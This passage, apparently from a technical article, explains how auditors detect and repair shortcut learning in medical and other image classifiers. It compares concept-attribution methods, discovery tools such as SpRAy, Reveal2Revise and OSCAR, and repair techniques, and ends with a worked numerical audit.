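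Hospitals and scanners are easy to match on but hard to edit in an image. The patient's record usually names them, so an auditor can label them without looking at the image. A probe would certainly have shown that the pneumonia network could encode the hospital, but not whether it used this information. A CAV for "Mount Sinai" might have pointed partly towards pneumonia because the two occurred together so often. An auditor using either method would have needed a dataset in which pneumonia was equally common at each hospital. Simply measuring AUC on that dataset would also have revealed much of the problem.

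Concept attribution adds little for network traffic, because addresses and ports are already named inputs that an auditor can change exactly. An auditor can also easily test directly whether a robot relies on the camera angle, by giving it the instruction for one task and the camera view from another.

The robot experiment offers some support for measuring activations. Gerigk and colleagues scored whether the activations for a crossed combination were closer to those for the task in the instruction or to those for the task that went with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the policy followed the cue. Using the score can save the time needed to run the robot, but it still requires crossed inputs. A probe would have been less useful, because probes could still decode the task from the image features after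 retraining had eliminated the shortcut in most policies.

The source tag and the padding are the hardest cases for either approach. A basic image editor can change both, so the main obstacle was thinking of the cue rather than measuring its effect. A list of concepts for horses would probably include manes, saddles and riders, but not a source tag. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with hand X-rays suggests that scoring those legitimate concepts would not reveal the tag.

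The judgements about plausible lists are vulnerable to hindsight bias. Surgical ink seems an obvious suspect to anyone who has read about it. Chest drains were a known concern by 2018, when Zech and colleagues warned that a model might miss pneumothoraces in emergency patients who had no drain. The same paper describes a conspicuous cue that they had overlooked. Mount Sinai's archive stored X-rays from the emergency department with the colours inverted, so that air looked white. A network could distinguish these with 100% accuracy from portable X-rays taken on the wards, but the researchers noticed the inversion only when they inspected the images by hand.

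### Why published cases cannot give a detection rate

A method's detection rate is the share of existing shortcuts that it finds. This rate can't be calculated from published cases, because they include only some of the shortcuts the method has found and give almost no information about how many exist.

Published cases are an unrepresentative sample of shortcuts. A tag that makes a classifier label a Ferrari as a horse is a more memorable figure than a slight difference in image compression. Researchers also have less reason to publish when a method finds nothing. Suppose that 100 models rely on a visible cue and 100 on a diffuse one, and that heatmaps expose 60 of the visible cues and 5 of the diffuse ones. If researchers publish only the successes, 60 of the 65 published cases, or 92%, will involve visible cues. Readers might conclude that most shortcuts are visible and that heatmaps usually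 find them, even though heatmaps missed about two-thirds of the total.

Some shortcuts are unlikely to enter the literature. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual medical audit compares groups defined by recorded attributes, so it cannot detect a problem caused by an image property that nobody recorded. Shortcuts are also less likely to be published when outsiders cannot access the model. Most of the models in the table are research models that outsiders could train or download, and only the skin classifier was an approved product, so the table is not evidence that commercial products have fewer shortcuts.

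Researchers also test new methods on famous cases, which can make those methods look better than they are. *Slicing Through Bias* searched automatically for groups of patients on whom a model did badly, and the results pointed to chest drains. But that hypothesis came partly from earlier work on drains. Without that work, the search might have produced the same groups and nobody might have recognised what the patients had in common.

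The same selection affects the comparison with concept attribution. Most of these researchers did not try concept attribution, so its absence from the "first evidence" column does not prove that it would have failed. The successes of direct tests also do not show how often those tests miss a shortcut.

Negative results, such as the one for the other team's hip-fracture network, are a partial remedy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* provides another example. It uses networks to check whether a property such as sharpness or contrast can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. These results cover only two properties of the data, so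 a model trained on the medical collections could still have learned another shortcut.

To estimate a real detection rate, auditors would have to choose models without knowing whether they were faulty, apply the same methods to all of them and report every result. They would also need a more thorough check, such as testing at many hospitals, to find some of the shortcuts that those methods missed.

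## Finding cues nobody has named, and checking the repair

TCAV could not have found the padding around aeroplane photographs unless somebody had listed it as a concept. Kumar (2026) warns in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that any fixed list may miss important parts of a model's computation. The unexplained share in Rane and colleagues' ICON scores can be a sign that a concept is missing, but it doesn't identify which one.

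Other methods use software to search the model itself for candidate cues. A person still has to work out what each cue is and whether the model should use it. The auditor can then try to repair the fault, which also tests the diagnosis.

### Ways to search without a list

SpRAy, the program that exposed the padding, makes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps. A small, separate group may mean that the model uses different evidence for those images. This works best when the cue is always in about the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues tried it on a network that detects melanoma. One group of heatmaps highlighted a dark circle that microscopes leave around the edge of a picture. Photographs with rulers formed a group only when the researchers ignored location and compared how much each neuron in a later layer contributed to the prediction.

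An auditor can also compare neurons instead of images. Software places neurons close together if they contribute to the same predictions, and the auditor looks at the images most relevant to any neurons far from the rest. In the melanoma network, these neurons responded to rulers and to a bluish tint.

An outlier may be a rare but valid sign of disease, and a strong shortcut may not be an outlier. Pahde and colleagues added a burst of static to half of the heart recordings that showed one condition. The network used the static so often that the altered recordings formed a large, ordinary group. PCX, a method that divides a class into its typical patterns of evidence, isolated them. But it missed a timestamp that the researchers had added to images of the gut. Adding the timestamp to every test image lowered one network's accuracy from 93% to 42%, yet none of the patterns PCX found for that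 network centred on the timestamp.

Some other methods break a layer's activations into a few recurring parts and treat each part as a candidate concept. Others rank image regions by their importance across a whole dataset. The same ideas work on sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) exposed three of the four shortcuts its classifiers had learned, including the use of laughter to identify applause. The three cues did not appear among the concepts found for classifiers trained without the shortcuts.

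Software cannot determine which candidates are legitimate. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) sorts the features inside an image model by how often they occur with a class and how much the model relies on them. It calls a feature causal if both are high. A chest drain could easily meet that definition in an archive where most pneumothorax X-rays show one.

### The four steps of Reveal2Revise

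Reveal2Revise combines the search with a repair. Pahde and colleagues extended an earlier version so that it also helps people label the images.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Groups images or neurons with similar explanations | What a group has in common, and whether it is legitimate evidence |
| Model the cue | Fits a CAV to the first examples and uses it to find more | Which of the high-scoring images really contain the cue |
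| Revise | Retrains or edits the model to reduce its use of the CAV | Which cues to suppress |
| Re-evaluate | Measures accuracy with and without the cue | Whether the remaining reliance and any loss of accuracy are acceptable |

The first decision can be difficult. For example, one pattern of evidence for harmless moles centred on reddened skin, and a dermatologist would have to judge whether the network should use that.

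The second step depends heavily on the choice of layer. In one network, a CAV for pacemakers distinguished X-rays with a pacemaker from those without, with an AUC of 0.70 in an early layer and 0.98 in a later one. A network can also represent a cue differently than a person would. When Pahde and colleagues used a CAV to mark the microscope circle, it highlighted only the circle's border, so a repair that needs the exact area might miss part of it.

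For the third step, they compared several repairs. One retrains the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to the CAV:

total loss = classification error + λ × (sensitivity along the CAV)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another repair, which requires no training, subtracts the CAV direction from the activations whenever the model runs. A selective version does this only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the cue.

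To measure the results, the researchers planted a dark circle on 20% of the melanoma photographs, a timestamp on 10% of the gut images with disease, and extra brightness on 10% of the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart. They then tested each model on clean images and on images that all had the cue. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the clean images first:

| Model | Skin, circle | Gut, timestamp | Chest, brightness |
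|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| Retrained with the penalty | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |
| CAV direction subtracted | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| Subtracted selectively | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |

Retraining worked best, probably because it lets the model learn to use other evidence. Subtraction can only take evidence away.

### Finding candidates in the model's mistakes

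In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for shortcuts without cue labels. Their method requires a trained model and held-out images labelled with the right answer.

For each class, one method collects the images that the model assigned to it, cuts them into patches, and breaks the patches' activations into about ten parts. The parts can only add together, never cancel out, which tends to make each one easier to recognise. An auditor can then look at the patches in which a part is strongest.

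To rank these candidates, the method examines the model's mistakes. A landbird that the model calls a waterbird is still a landbird, so its body should provide the right evidence. What is missing is more likely to be a land background. The method uses the gradient to move the image's activations in the direction that would correct the mistake, then checks which concepts have appeared or disappeared. The score for a concept is:

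score = ½ × [(share of missed images with the concept after the step − share before) + (share of false alarms with it before the step − share after)]

Suppose a "vegetation" concept is present in 20% of missed landbirds before the step and 90% after it. Among waterbirds mistaken for landbirds, it is present in 85% before and 25% after. The score is ½ × (0.70 + 0.60) = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag anything above 0.55, a threshold they chose using datasets with known cues.

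The reasoning may not carry over to medicine. A network can miss a small pneumothorax because the signs in the lung are faint. The corrective step would then add signs of disease, and core evidence could get a high score. The method also needs enough mistakes, which are scarce when the held-out images have the same correlations as the training data.

The researchers next removed the flagged concepts from the activations without retraining, and compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. The ranges cover different held-out sets.

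| Images and known cue | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Hair colour in faces, gender | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Digits, colour | 31.2% | 15.0–30.4% | 4.6–19.1% |
| Digits, no shortcut learned | 88.3% | 75.5–82.4% | 79.3–81.5% |

The bird result is strong evidence that the flagged concepts mattered. The face result is weaker evidence because the effect of removing random concepts varied greatly between runs.

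The candidates for faces also show why a person has to interpret them. The dataset's known cue is gender, but one of the concepts flagged for blond hair seemed to represent the hair's length and shape. An image-labelling program described that concept's patches as "human hair" and "hair wig". An auditor would have to decide whether the model was using long hair as a stand-in for gender.

The digit experiments show two ways a repair can fail. In the networks that had learned the colour shortcut, the flagged concepts matched colour well, but removing them did not help. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were too entangled to separate. In the networks without a shortcut, the method still raised one or two false alarms on average, and removing those concepts did harm. An auditor who saw only that accuracy had fallen could not tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or just the repair.

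Knowing the cue still helps a great deal. Methods that use labels for the cue reach a worst-group accuracy of 87% to 93% on the bird images, though with a larger network.

### Following a candidate through the layers

*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines what happens to discovered concepts inside the network. It applies automatic concept discovery to a model that has learned a shortcut, then tests those concepts on images where the correlation behind the shortcut has changed. A concept that predicted the answer only before the change is a good candidate for the shortcut cue.

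The paper then reports that the same concepts were still present as distinct, localised patterns in a model trained without the shortcut. They predicted the answer again once the original correlation returned. A model can therefore encode discovered concepts, like named ones, without relying on them.

In the model with the shortcut, the concepts could be traced through most of the layers and faded only in the last stage, where the network pools information from across the image. Weakening the concepts changed how much the predictions relied on them. This is better evidence of a shortcut than only finding the concepts, although someone still has to look at the patterns and identify them.

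### Ranking regions when the cue is invisible

Some attributes, such as sex in a brain scan, have no obvious visible form. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR to find where in the image such a shortcut might come from. It compares three models:

- the model under audit
- a model for the same task, trained on data in which the attribute is balanced
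- a model trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks them by their importance in each model's heatmaps, and takes the median rank over the whole dataset. If the audited model relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model. But both might rank the lungs highly just because the lungs fill much of the picture, so OSCAR also calculates a *partial correlation*, which removes what the balanced model explains:

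partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)]

Here r₁ is the correlation between the audited model and the sex model, and r₂ and r₃ are their correlations with the balanced model. Suppose r₁ is 0.60. If r₂ and r₃ are both 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.47, which suggests a shortcut. If r₂ and r₃ are both 0.80, the partial correlation falls to −0.11, and the balanced model accounts for all the resemblance between the audited model and the sex model.

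Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with gender or sex as the attribute. The correlations were stable when they retrained the models, but changed with how strongly the attribute was linked to the answer in the training data.

Averaging over a dataset can hide a cue that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a map for each image and groups similar maps. Across five image collections and two types of network, it found that a single dataset could contain several patterns with different error rates. An auditor could start with the groups that contain the most errors. Covering the regions linked to the task made the models much less accurate. Suppressing the shortcut regions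 while strengthening the task regions generally narrowed the gaps between groups.

Both versions can locate a cue that nobody has described, but only if the auditor names the attribute in advance and has labels for it. An auditor who considered only the patient's sex would not find a scanner effect this way. The maps also need careful interpretation, because a region can score highly when both models rank it *lower* than expected. A map that highlights the lower chest would not show whether the cue was breast tissue, heart size or the way staff positioned the patient.

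### What a repair can show

If a model relies on a cue and a repair removes only that reliance, accuracy should rise on images where the usual correlation is broken, such as those in Kina and Petersen's misaligned group. Such a rise supports the diagnosis, especially if a random repair of the same size does not raise accuracy too.

Retraining on data in which drains are equally common among sick and healthy patients will also reduce the link between pneumothorax and anything that accompanies drains, such as lying in bed. An improvement would therefore show that the original data contained a shortcut, but not that the drain was the cue. Testing the model on images with the drain edited out, both before and after retraining, would show more clearly whether it was.

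A concept score is a poor way to check the repair, particularly if the repair targeted the same score. Pahde and colleagues' results for the microscope circle in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, are a good example:

| Model | Sensitivity along the CAV | Accuracy with the circle on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.47 | 27% |
| Retrained with a penalty on the CAV | 0.00 | 31% |
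| CAV direction subtracted | 0.42 | 30% |
| Retrained with a penalty on the circle's pixels | 0.24 | 59% |

The penalty on the CAV looked completely successful when judged by sensitivity, but the model was still wrong about most of the images with a circle. In the heart recordings, subtracting the CAV direction cut false alarms caused by the static from 43% to 2%, even though the TCAV score moved slightly further from 0.5, which wrongly suggested that the model relied more on the static.

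### Repairs that remove too much or move the problem

A CAV for a cue may also point partly towards core evidence. When Pahde and colleagues subtracted the circle's direction from every image in VGG16, accuracy on clean skin photographs fell from 85% to 42%. Subtracting it selectively kept accuracy at 84%. An auditor who tested only images with the circle would have seen almost no difference between the two repairs (58% and 59% accuracy).

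As with Kina and Petersen's rescaling, removing a shortcut usually reduces performance on ordinary images. When Wang and Lu removed the backgrounds from the bird photographs before classifying them, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on birds against their usual background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. The fall could be due partly to losing the shortcut's help and partly to damage from the editing. Their own repair, which replaces the cue's activations at a layer chosen for each image, reached 93.8% worst-group accuracy and 97.2% on birds against their usual background, so much of the loss was avoidable. This repair requires a mask showing where the cue is.

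A repaired model can also switch to another cue. UrbanCars, a collection of car photographs that Wang and Lu also used, has two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. The paper that introduced it reports that reducing one shortcut can strengthen others. After repairing a model's reliance on drains, an auditor should therefore retest cues such as the patient's position. Similarly, *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* warns that deleting a concept from a concept bottleneck model does not prevent shortcuts if the part of the model that predicts the concepts is incomplete or mixes them together.

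The same cue can even come back in a different form. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* using *reliance shaping*, which penalises the output's dependence on a cue's direction, as the retraining in Reveal2Revise does. To make the task as hard as possible, they trained on 2,066 pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did.

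The researchers showed the model 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and took the average difference in activations as the background's direction. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with reliance shaping, depending on how they measured the model's reliance on the background.

Updating the direction during training was important because, when the penalty stayed on the original one, the network learned to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating the direction every 100 training steps mostly prevented this. Something similar may have happened in Pahde and colleagues' transformer, although an inaccurate CAV could also explain their result.

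The experiments also show how a probe can mislead someone checking a repair. With some versions of the penalty, the original probe could still read the background almost perfectly, although the network no longer relied on it much. With LEACE, a method that erases a concept so that linear probes cannot read it, a new linear probe in that layer had an AUC of only 0.59, so an auditor who used only that probe might have concluded that the information was gone. But a more flexible probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes could read the background again within two layers.

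To repair a known cue, reliance shaping needs pairs of images that show how the cue changes the activations. An auditor can also use these pairs for a counterfactual test. Fel and colleagues took a step towards finding unnamed cues by using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to pick out spurious concepts in chest X-rays automatically.

### A worked audit

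Suppose an auditor has 50 candidate cues for a pneumothorax classifier, some from doctors and some from a discovery method. The classifier relies on four of them in a way that will cause errors after deployment. A concept-attribution screen catches three of the four and wrongly flags 10% of the other 46, or about five. Three of the roughly eight flags are true, so any one flag is more likely false than true.

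The auditor then edits each flagged cue in a set of X-rays and measures the change in the output. Suppose this check confirms 90% of the real cues and 5% of the false ones. These are the expected numbers, compared with running the check on every candidate:

| | Real cues | False alarms | Share that are real | Cues to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 3.0 | 4.6 | 39% | 0 |
| Screen, then check the flags | 2.7 | 0.2 | 92% | About 8 |
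| Check all 50 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 61% | 50 |

The check removes nearly all the false alarms, which could spare the hospital several harmful repairs. It cannot find the real cue that the screen missed, which is among the 42 unflagged candidates. Testing ten of these at random would have only about a one in four chance of including it, so testing the ones a doctor considers most dangerous would be better. If the edits are easy to make, the auditor can skip the screen and test every candidate.

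The figures assume that the two steps make unrelated mistakes. But the same correlation between drains and pneumothorax could cause errors in both the CAV and the image editor, and the check would then confirm more than 5% of the false alarms.

Suppose the classifier also relies on a source tag that is not among the 50 candidates. The screen has no examples of the tag from which to learn a CAV, and the auditor has no reason to edit the tag. The audit could give the same results whether or not the model used it.

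A discovery method might add the tag to the list, but it would add other candidates too. If it proposed 100 more and only the tag was real, the screen would have a 75% chance of catching the tag but would also produce about ten more false flags on average. The share of flags that were real would fall from 39% to about 21%, and the auditor would have about 18 cues to edit instead of eight.

If the classifier still does much worse at a second hospital after the confirmed cues are repaired, the cause could be the tag (the real cue that the screen missed), an incomplete repair, or patients whose disease is harder to see.
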